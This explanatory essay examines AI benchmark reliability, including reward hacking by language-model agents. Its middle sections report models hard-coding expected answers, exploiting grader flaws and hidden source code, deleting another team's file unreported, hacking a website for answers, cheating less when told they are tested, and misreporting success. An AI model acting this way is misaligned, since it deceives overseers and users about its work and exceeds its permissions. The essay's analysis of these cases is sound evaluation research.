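These differences are far too large to be noise, and they suggest that developers have considerable control over how often their models guess. OpenAI's rate at maximum effort had already fallen from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). The later rise to 59% is harder to interpret because Artificial Analysis revised its questions in between.

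A model that declined every question would have a guessing rate of zero, so a low rate isn't a sign of knowledge. A model with a high rate can still have a good net score. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% of answers right and a net score of 67. It must have got about 12% wrong, which is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right. It leads because its accuracy is so high, even though it guesses about as readily as GPT-6.2 Astra. Someone who plans to rely on a model's answers needs to see both its accuracy and its guessing rate.

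Penalties also give developers a new way to raise scores. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the model's gains on the Intelligence Index partly to fewer hallucinations. This helps most users, but it reflects greater caution rather than greater knowledge.

### Incentives and fair preparation

High scores are worth a lot of money. Forlini notes that topping a leaderboard helps a company win customers and sometimes hire engineers and researchers. Scores also shape what investors believe, and OpenAI may go public in 2027. Corporate buyers use scores to choose products. When OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro in July 2026, Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026) warned that purchasing decisions based on the benchmark's scores rested on faulty data.

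The pressure to game a benchmark grows as it ages. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, write that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models all score near the top. A trick that adds two points can then decide which model ranks first. A company that refuses to use such tricks looks worse than its rivals even if its model is just as good, so one company's restraint achieves little unless testers impose the same conditions on everyone.

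Preparation is legitimate when the gain carries over to new problems. Training on many thousands of repaired bugs can therefore be fair, but memorising the fixes to 500 published ones is not. Running a model at maximum effort with a powerful harness is fair if customers can buy both, the price appears next to the score, and rival models get the same treatment. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that scores often shift in the last days before a launch because the model and its settings are still changing. He would like companies that revise a published score to say what changed in the test.

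## How AI systems earn marks without doing the task

AI models, like their developers, can raise a score without raising ability. A model that writes and runs code can find and exploit a flaw in the scoring, and its training may have taught it to do so. This is called reward hacking, which means earning reward or marks through such a flaw instead of by doing the task as intended.

### How a checker teaches the wrong lesson

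Suppose a developer is training a model to write programs, and one exercise is to write a program that decides whether a year is a leap year. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that century years must be divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year and 1900 wasn't. An automatic checker runs the program on 2019, 2020, 2023 and 2024, and the model earns a reward if all four answers are right. The model can see which years the checker uses.

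Three different programs would earn the reward. One applies the full leap-year rule. Another only checks whether the year is divisible by 4, so it is wrong about 1900. A third is hard-coded to answer "yes" only for 2020 and 2024, so it is wrong about 2028. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behavior more likely, so it reinforces all three equally.

On harder exercises, a list of the expected answers is more likely to pass than an honest program. Suppose honest programs pass 20% of the time and lists always pass. If the model writes 90 honest programs and 10 lists, 18 of the honest programs and all 10 lists earn a reward, so lists make up 10% of the attempts but 36% of the rewarded ones. If the next version of the model writes lists 36% of the time and honest programs still pass 20% of the time, lists make up 74% of the rewarded attempts. After another round of the same process, they make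 up 93%.

Real training moves in smaller steps, and honest programs usually improve along the way, which weakens the effect. If honest programs always passed, lists would have no advantage, so we should expect most cheating on tasks that a model finds hard. Consistent with this, Rogero (2026) reports in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that some models that didn't cheat on the standard tasks of Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) did so on harder versions. Across 13 models, Thaman found cheating rates between 0% and 13.9%.

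Rogero also describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research of what OpenAI's o3 did when its instructions conflicted with what the grader would reward. The model strongly favoured the rewarded behaviour, and did so more as training went on.

The same process can produce habits that nobody would call cheating. OpenAI trained a model to have a "Nerdy" personality, using a reward model that happened to give higher scores to answers mentioning goblins. The model began mentioning them more often, OpenAI used some of its answers to train later models, and several versions of ChatGPT ended up mentioning goblins excessively.

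A developer could test the leap-year program on additional secret years. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, compared this remedy with others on programming problems where agents could easily write the expected answers into their code. An AI judge caught the clear cases very well, and hidden tests improved detection only slightly. The judge has an advantage because it can read the code, where a list of answers is obvious, while hidden tests catch the list only if they include a year it gets wrong.

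### Full marks with no task solved

Benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out many steps on a computer, have more complicated checkers than this one and more places for flaws. In April 2026, a team at Berkeley's Center for Responsible, Decentralized Intelligence published an audit of eight such benchmarks. The researchers built a program to score as high as possible without doing any of the work.

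*How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the team's agent scored about 100% on six benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld without solving a single task. The six were SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench, WebArena, FieldWorkArena and CAR-bench. The eight benchmarks cover work such as repairing software, typing commands, using websites and operating a desktop computer. *Ten Lines of Code Scored 100%. One Agent Broke Eight Benchmarks* (Floyd) reports that ten lines of code were enough to get full marks on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and that most runs didn't involve a language model.

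daily.dev, a news site for programmers, lists a few classes of flaws. The most basic was that the agent was not kept separate from the software that graded it. Some benchmarks supplied the answers along with the questions. Others trusted the agent's output, matched answers too loosely, or used an AI judge that the agent's own text could influence. One checker never looked at what the answer said. *How We Broke Top AI Agent Benchmarks*, the researchers' own account, describes the evaluations as "not designed to resist a system that optimizes for the score". *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, sorts past incidents into eight recurring patterns and turns them into a checklist for benchmark designers.

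The audit is strong evidence that a high score alone can't prove ability, but it is very weak evidence that any particular score was false, because an exploit can exist without anyone using it. The published scores also give some reason to doubt that leading models were using these exploits routinely. The best models had reached 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified by February 2026, while a model that used the Berkeley team's exploit throughout would have scored 100%.

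Checking whether models cheat requires reading what they did. In June 2026, the coding company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. According to Rogero, the auditor judged that in 63% of the successful repairs, the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

The 63% of successes that used retrieved solutions may include tasks the model could have solved alone. Suppose the model had passed 500 of the 731 tasks, or 68%. About 315 of those passes would be retrieved solutions, leaving 185, or 25% of all the tasks. The model's score without retrieval could then be anywhere from 25% to 68%, depending on how many of the 315 it could have solved alone. Evaluators can find out by running the test again without access to the answers. When Scale AI blocked the website that hosted many benchmarks' answers, models' performance fell by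 about 15%, according to NIST. Most of their performance therefore didn't depend on looking up answers on that site.

### What counts as cheating

NIST defines cheating by the evaluator's intent, so the leap-year list is cheating even if the model had no reason to think that lists were against the rules. This definition is sensible for measuring ability, because a score from the list is equally uninformative whatever the model understood. NIST treats the model's willingness to defy its instructions as a separate question, which matters more when the model is used at work. NIST also says that loopholes make comparisons unfair, because they penalise models that follow the spirit of the task.

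METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, uses a definition close to NIST's. It counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows.

The security company Gray Swan defines cheating more broadly, to cover tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent shouldn't cross (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one of the company's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report this. Because the agent did free up the space, a test of ability might have passed it. Cheating rates based on different definitions aren't comparable, even for the same model.

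### One model, three results

METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. A task's length is the time people take to complete it. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (METR, 2026) reports that METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

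METR then had to decide what to do with those runs, and calculated the result in three ways:

| Cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The way we count cheating can change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take people 16 hours. It completes three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Counting the cheating as failure gives a 30% success rate and a time horizon below 16 hours. Counting it as success gives a 70% success rate and a time horizon above 16 hours. Leaving those four runs out gives three successes in six attempts and a time horizon of exactly 16 hours.

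A few runs can change the estimate a lot because METR has few long tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Excluding the runs in which Sol cheated left no data for several of the informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of that interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

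Each method also makes an assumption that may be false. Counting cheating as failure, which is METR's standard practice, assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly. Excluding the attempts where it cheated assumes that those tasks were no harder for it than the others, which is unlikely if models cheat mostly when they are stuck. Counting cheating as success assumes that finding the answer shows the same ability as working it out. The standard practice seems best for a cautious estimate of honest performance, but any cheating that METR missed would still count as success.

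METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. OpenAI's lawyers had to approve the report, but METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

Models other than Sol also cheated on long tasks. In an earlier report covering February and March 2026, METR found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

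METR also thinks that the wording of a task affects how often models cheat. In 2025 it tried adding instructions to a task on which an agent had cheated in 80% of runs. "Please do not cheat" made no difference. "Please do not reward hack" lowered the rate to 70%, but asking the agent to use only methods the task's designer probably intended raised it to 95%. All the rates are multiples of five, which suggests that there were few runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Even so, none of these instructions stopped the agent from cheating in most runs.

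METR's November update changed the tasks instead. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one task, models had to design new tests for AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. A task like this has no answer key for a model to find, though a model might still learn to write designs that merely look impressive to the people scoring them.

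### Do the newest models cheat less?

In December 2026 Gray Swan published much lower cheating rates for some new models. Its test puts agents in 25 scenarios across 11 environments, repeats each variant five times, and averages the share of runs in which the agent cheated. The company keeps the scenarios private so that they don't end up in training data.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
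| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from Faisal, the one for Gemini 4 Neon from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, and the rest from a TechCrunch report that InternetUA (2026) published in Ukrainian. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates.

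The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is large enough to suggest that training on checkable rewards does not inevitably lead to cheating. OpenAI's own monitoring also suggests this. The company reports that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks.

But Gray Swan describes its scenarios as ordinary tasks, while METR found much of the cheating it reported on very long ones. A model could behave well when clearing storage and still cheat on a problem that would take a person a week. On a benchmark by the research group Goodhart Labs, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although Gray Swan gives both Claude models the same low rate. It is safest to conclude only that some new models cheat much less in many situations, since they may cheat more often in others.

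### Models that recognise a test

A low rate may also reflect how a model behaves when it detects that it is being checked. The Goodhart Labs figures come from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. It describes a small experiment with a honeypot, a task designed to offer a tempting shortcut. The author ran the task in its original form, then again with an opening line that described the environment as part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave.

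Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The line gave no new information about how to do the task, so the large drop for Fable 5.2 suggests that it behaves better when told it is being tested.

The author calls the results "very tentative" because the work took only a couple of days. After a reader's comment, the author dropped the post's original title, which had called the model "very, very paranoid". The runs were expensive, so the experiment tested only one change, a blunt statement at the start of the task, which the author had picked from earlier work as the most telling. Real tasks don't normally begin with such a statement. The experiment shows that the statement affected one model on one task, but not how often Fable 5.2 recognises a test without help, or how much it would cheat if it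 didn't recognise one.

The post's author at first thought the graders were wrong to mark some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating, because its descriptions of its solutions sounded honest. On a closer look, the descriptions didn't match the code. Fable 5.2 also exploited a weakness in a public benchmark task that wasn't a honeypot. The author tentatively estimates that Fable 5.2 lied, exaggerated its success and exploited weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 did.

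Anthropic's tests suggest that models are recognizing more often when they are being tested. Its researchers look inside a model for signs that it is treating a situation as a test and that this affects its behavior. They found such signs in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

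A test that a model recognises as artificial could exaggerate cheating as well as hide it. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* describes research at Google DeepMind in which Gemini models recognised that a scenario was artificial but didn't reliably behave better. They acted unethically more often when they took the scenario for a puzzle or a hacking contest.

A model that cheats less when it recognises a test earns more of its marks by doing the tasks, so its score reflects its ability more accurately, but its measured rate of cheating is a worse guide to how it behaves outside tests. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, and said that a successor that showed much less misbehaviour could be more worrying if training had taught it to avoid detection. Developers can accidentally teach models to do this. Rogero cites research in which developers based part of the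 training reward on monitoring models' written reasoning, and the models learned to disguise that reasoning while still cheating.

### Inability or misdirected ability?

Cheating may mean that the model couldn't do the task. Models tend to cheat more on harder tasks, which supports this interpretation. In a reasoning log that Rogero quotes, an OpenAI model in training settles on a shortcut after its program keeps running out of time. If so, METR's standard practice of counting a cheating run as a failure gives the right score.

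The other interpretation is that the model has the ability but uses it to get marks. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) gives an example from the training of Fable 5.2. The model sometimes gave a published answer that it knew was wrong because it suspected that this was the answer in the key. It reasoned correctly that the true answer would lose marks. A grader who saw only the final answer could not tell what the model knew.

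The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models cheat less, as they should if models cheat only because they can't do the task. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic changed the tasks in common benchmarks so that a model could pass only by cheating. NIST reports that some leading models cheated in most cases, and that more capable models generally cheated more. Rogero notes that Claude models were an exception, and that more capable models cheated less on another benchmark, SpecBench. Impossible tasks give a clear measure of willingness to cheat, but they don't show whether a model that cheats on a possible task could have solved it.

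Models sometimes cheat on tasks they could have done and sometimes on tasks they couldn't, and a record of the cheating often doesn't show which. Repeating the task without the loophole can settle the question. If the model then succeeds, it had the ability all along, while repeated failure is better explained by inability. Until someone has run this test, a cheating run is best treated as missing evidence about the ability being tested. The run can still show other skills, such as finding hidden source code, but a customer who asked for working software hasn't received it, whether or not the model could have written it.

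### Acemoglu on narrow metrics

In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) blames how companies train their models. He argues that reinforcement learning trains models to maximize imperfect measures such as user approval, task completion and benchmark scores, and that this produces "distorted intelligence", which is capable but prone to cheating, overconfidence and flattery. In his main example, from July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked the website Hugging Face while looking for answers to a cybersecurity test. One agent wrote in its reasoning that this was outside the intended scope, but that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

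Acemoglu also suspects that a habit that raises a model's score in one subject could distort its work in others. Companies train one large model for coding, then for legal work, then for mathematics, and each round adjusts the whole model. He admits that nobody can be sure of this, because the models are so complex and opaque. Some evidence supports him, though. Rogero reports that Anthropic's researchers found much more deception and sabotage of safety research in models that had learned to reward hack.

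He proposes using simpler metrics that are harder to game, and confining models to clearly defined areas such as legal work. But a simple metric can still be easy to game. The leap-year checker is about as simple as a metric can be, and a model can game it with a list of two years. If Gray Swan's results for the latest general-purpose models hold up outside its tests, a model also doesn't have to be narrow to cheat rarely. Confining a legal model to legal work would limit the harm it could do elsewhere, but if its training rewarded every contract with the right headings, it could still learn to write contracts with the wrong terms.

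## What benchmark scores still reveal about ability

Inflated benchmark scores can still be useful for ranking models, because an error that affects every model equally doesn't change their order. The main defence of benchmarks is that they have usually ranked models correctly, even when the individual scores meant little.

In an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt agrees with critics that benchmarks encourage gaming and that results often don't carry over to the real world. But he argues that anyone who thinks AI has made real progress has to accept that benchmarks worked in some sense, because the field advanced by competing on them. That competition gave researchers a ranking of models, and rankings hold up surprisingly well from one dataset to the next, even though accuracy figures change between similar datasets. Popular models finish in much the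 same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, as they do on ImageNet. Models that do better on ImageNet also tend to do better on many other datasets.

### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

By 2019, researchers had been comparing models on the same ImageNet photographs for years, so the models might have become suited to those photographs in particular. Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs, Ludwig Schmidt and Vaishaal Shankar checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by running existing models on a new test of 10,000 photographs, which they built by following the original team's procedure as closely as they could.

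Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 points on the new photographs. AlexNet, the 2012 winner, went from 56.5% to 44.0%, and one of the best models of 2019 went from 82.9% to 72.2%. But the models' ranking hardly changed, and the newer model's lead over AlexNet grew slightly, from 26.4 points to 28.2. If years of competition had merely fitted models to the old photographs, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy.

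The size of the drop depended on how the researchers picked the photographs. They showed candidate photographs to paid workers, who marked the ones that contained a given object, such as a goldfish. For the main version of the test, the researchers chose photographs that workers had marked about as often as those in the original test, and the average score was about 12 points lower than on the original. When they chose the photographs that workers agreed on most, the average was about 2 points higher.

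In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues later traced most of the 12-point drop to chance. Only a few workers had judged each photograph, so some photographs got enough votes by chance to be included, though they were harder than their votes suggested. After the researchers corrected for this, about 3.6 points of the drop remained unexplained. A model's accuracy on ImageNet therefore depends partly on how the photographs were chosen, but the models' ranking stayed the same when the photographs changed.

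Hardt describes a more extreme test using ImageNot, a dataset the same size as ImageNet but filled with noisy pictures from the web and intended to be as different from ImageNet as possible. Researchers trained the main network designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

Rankings lose their meaning once every model is close to a perfect score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* cites MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy. That is about 13 mistakes on 10,000 digits, so a model with 15 mistakes could rank lower because of two badly written digits.

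### Whether language models keep their order

Nobody has shown the same stability for language models, and Hardt doesn't claim it. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems page about his group's work, describes why benchmarks give valid rankings at all as an open question. Without a good answer, we can't assume that what held for photographs will hold elsewhere.

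There are also specific reasons to doubt language-model rankings. The networks that competed on ImageNet mostly learned from the same photographs, so a higher score pointed to a better method. Language models learn from different and often secret collections of text, so a weaker model may score higher because it had more training on the kind of question in the test. Hardt compares it to a worse student who has prepared better for the exam. Language-model leaderboards also tend to combine many tasks, which makes the rankings less stable.

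In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt gave 61 models the same extra training before testing them on 24 benchmarks, to correct for unequal practice. The benchmarks often ranked the models differently as released, but the rankings were much more similar after the extra training. This is good evidence that language models have a fairly stable order after such training, though it may differ from their order as released.

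Testers are also running out of people who can mark the answers. Some testers use language models as judges instead, though these models tend to favour their own answers. Testers can correct for this by having people mark a sample. But when the new model is at least as good as the judge, even the best possible correction saves no more than half of the human marking.

For now, a large gap between two language models' scores on the same test, under the same conditions, is good evidence about which one is better at that kind of question, but a gap of one or two points isn't.

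### How carefully researchers build benchmarks

The review by Bean and colleagues is the broadest evidence that many scores are poorly supported. The researchers started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and an AI model cut these to 522. The 29 experts then read those papers, kept 445 and answered 21 questions about each. Two experts independently reviewed 46 of the papers, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the review's percentages are approximate.

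The experts found contested definitions, convenience samples and missing statistics among the benchmarks. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling, and only 53.4% came with any evidence that they measured what their builders claimed.

These faults weaken different claims. If researchers disagree about what "reasoning" means, we should doubt that the top model reasons best, but it still answered the most questions correctly. Convenience sampling mostly makes it harder to predict how a model would do on other questions. Missing statistics are the main problem for rankings, because without them readers can't tell whether a model's lead is due to chance.

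Suppose two models take the same 1,000 questions and score 92% and 88%. They will agree on most of them, so the evidence that one model is better comes from the questions that only one gets right. If the higher-scoring model alone gets 50 right and the other alone gets 10 right, luck is a very unlikely explanation. With 100 questions and the same scores and pattern, the split would be five to one, and two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time.

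Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders define what they want to measure, keep other skills out of the score, sample questions representatively, and state the weaknesses of any data they reuse. They also recommend preparing for contamination, using statistical tests, studying the errors models make, and justifying the claim that the benchmark is valid. Studying errors seems especially worthwhile, because it takes little effort and can show that a benchmark measures something other than the skill it claims to measure. For example, if most failures on a reasoning benchmark are badly formatted answers, the benchmark mainly tests formatting.

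The review covers only peer-reviewed conference papers. It leaves out many benchmarks that companies and independent testers publish themselves, so its percentages may not apply to the tests now featured in product launches.

### Code that passes and code that gets merged

To find out whether a score predicts useful work, researchers have to compare it with a judgement of that work. This is fairly easy for software. Most coding benchmarks accept a change if it passes automatic tests, but the maintainers of a real project also want code that other people can read, that follows the project's conventions, and that comes with its own tests and documentation.

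In 2025, METR tested an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from open-source projects. The agent passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but none of the passing changes that METR's reviewers examined was ready to merge. In a later METR study, maintainers judged AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests and rejected half of them over code quality and broken conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026).

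A rejected change may need only a few minutes' work, so it can still save time. But someone has to do that work, and a company that expected finished repairs would be disappointed.

The coding company Cognition tries to measure acceptance directly in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which grades a change on whether a maintainer would merge it. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Older models had passed 80% on SWE-bench Verified nine months earlier. The benchmarks use different tasks, so we can't subtract one score from the other, but a reader who took 80% as the share of programming work a model could finish would have been badly misled.

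The models could keep the same ranking under this stricter marking. Suppose model A passes the tests on 80% of tasks and model B on 60%. If maintainers reject half of the passing changes from each, A still leads by 40% to 30%. But if they accept 40% of A's passing changes and 70% of B's, B leads by 42% to 32%. This could happen if A's developer trained it heavily to pass tests, while B's developer also rewarded tidy code. A buyer who knows only that maintainers reject half of passing changes overall can't tell which case applies.

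Programmers want AI to help them finish sooner, as well as to write mergeable code. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers work on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and decided at random when they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer with it, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Those tools are now old, and METR had difficulty repeating the study with newer ones because developers had come to rely on AI, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The 2025 result is therefore a poor guide to how much today's models help, but it showed that a model could score well on coding benchmarks and still slow experts down.

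### Time horizons: a good trend and a rough level

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to turn a score into something practical. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which we can write as

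P(success) = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

where t is the time people take, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. σ is the same curve that Ho and colleagues used. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. If h is 4 hours and β is 0.6, the model succeeds on about 77% of one-hour tasks and 35% of eight-hour tasks. It reaches 80% only on tasks of about 48 minutes.

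A model with a 50% success rate can succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Trying again would have helped only with the remaining tasks.

The estimates are also very imprecise. METR's David Rein, quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI, calls the measurement "extremely noisy." METR (2026) stressed in January that its figure for Claude Opus 4.5, 4 hours and 49 minutes, had a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Opus 4.6, the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

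Much of the uncertainty comes from a shortage of long tasks. METR's expanded suite (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that the choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the calculation to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if METR's human times were all too long or all too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3.

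If METR estimates horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours for three successive models when the true figures are 2.3, 4.6 and 9.2, all three estimates are far too low, but the horizon still doubles with each model. An error that affects long tasks more than short ones would distort the trend, though. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that stronger professionals had attempted the harder tasks. If they did, METR underestimated the length of those tasks, and horizons have been growing faster than METR estimated.

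The growth rate also depends on the period measured. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* gives a doubling time of seven months for models released between 2019 and 2025, while Newsroom America gives four months. Growth was faster in the later years, so a trend line that starts later is steeper.

The doublings also do not represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. Fithian found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

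Kinniment and colleagues found in METR's November 2026 update that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America. For example, the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In an evaluation published the same month, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results a computer can check. METR based this mainly on one task, a race to train a small language model, and on information from Anthropic. METR was uncertain, but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

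METR warns that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, which involves other people and goals that no program can score. The writer Ramez Naam thinks this makes forecasts based on those tasks badly wrong. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares the forecasts with what OpenAI and Google have published about AI's performance in their own research. At an 80% success rate, the forecast horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's.

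If horizons double every four months, a factor of 33 represents about 20 months of progress. Naam used horizons that other people had extrapolated from Epoch AI's capabilities index, so his comparison doesn't directly test METR's measurements, and part of the gap could come from the extrapolation. But he also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If this continues, a reliable trend on clean tasks will be a poor guide to both the horizon in real work and how fast it grows.

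### Problems nobody had solved

Some evidence of ability comes from problems that have no known answers to leak. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

A model can't recall a proof that nobody has written. It can recall methods from other proofs, as mathematicians do, but a mathematics test is supposed to measure the ability to choose and combine those methods to settle a new question. Some problems are listed as open only because people have overlooked an old paper that solves them. In October 2025, for instance, an OpenAI executive credited GPT-5 with solving several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found existing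 solutions. Such oversights could account for a few obscure problems, but hardly for hundreds.

The model also couldn't easily have passed off wrong proofs as correct. About 45% of the papers came with proof code for Lean, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, so impressive writing doesn't help. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

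A percentage means little unless we know how hard the questions are. The 372 problems are about 9% of the total, which would be a terrible exam result, but even one solution would have been impressive because nobody had solved these problems before.

This success doesn't validate any particular benchmark. A model that proves new theorems could also have memorised the answers to GSM8K. To validate a mathematics benchmark with open problems, researchers would have to give the same problems to many models and see whether those with higher scores solved more. They would also need new problems each time, because a published proof can end up in the next model's training data.

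A benchmark score also does not show that the model is equally good at other things. Developers can use automatic checks to reward a model for correct proofs, and reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to appear, as in choosing a new direction for research. METR's results on judgement suggest that ability in one kind of task is a poor guide to ability in the other.

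### How sceptical researchers use leaderboards

Many people who choose models know about these problems and look at rankings anyway. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer science researchers, most of them doctoral students, for 30 to 45 minutes each. All eight were sceptical of leaderboards, and seven knew that companies could game fixed benchmarks, but the paper concludes that they still used rankings as "weak priors", or rough starting points. One researcher described a ranking as a way to "limit my search space".

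This paradox looks less general than it sounds, given the paper's counts. Five of the eight participants knew little or nothing about leaderboards before the study, and only three described using one to narrow their options. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues, and seven trusted their own trials of models more than rankings. The researchers recruited through one Canadian university and by referral, so the results may not apply elsewhere.

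The pressure to use leaderboards also varied by field. All three specialists in language processing said reviewers expected them to compare their work with the top-ranked models. One participant said reviewers had asked why they hadn't used a larger model, which their university couldn't afford to run. Researchers who study how people use computers, or who work on systems and privacy, felt no such pressure.

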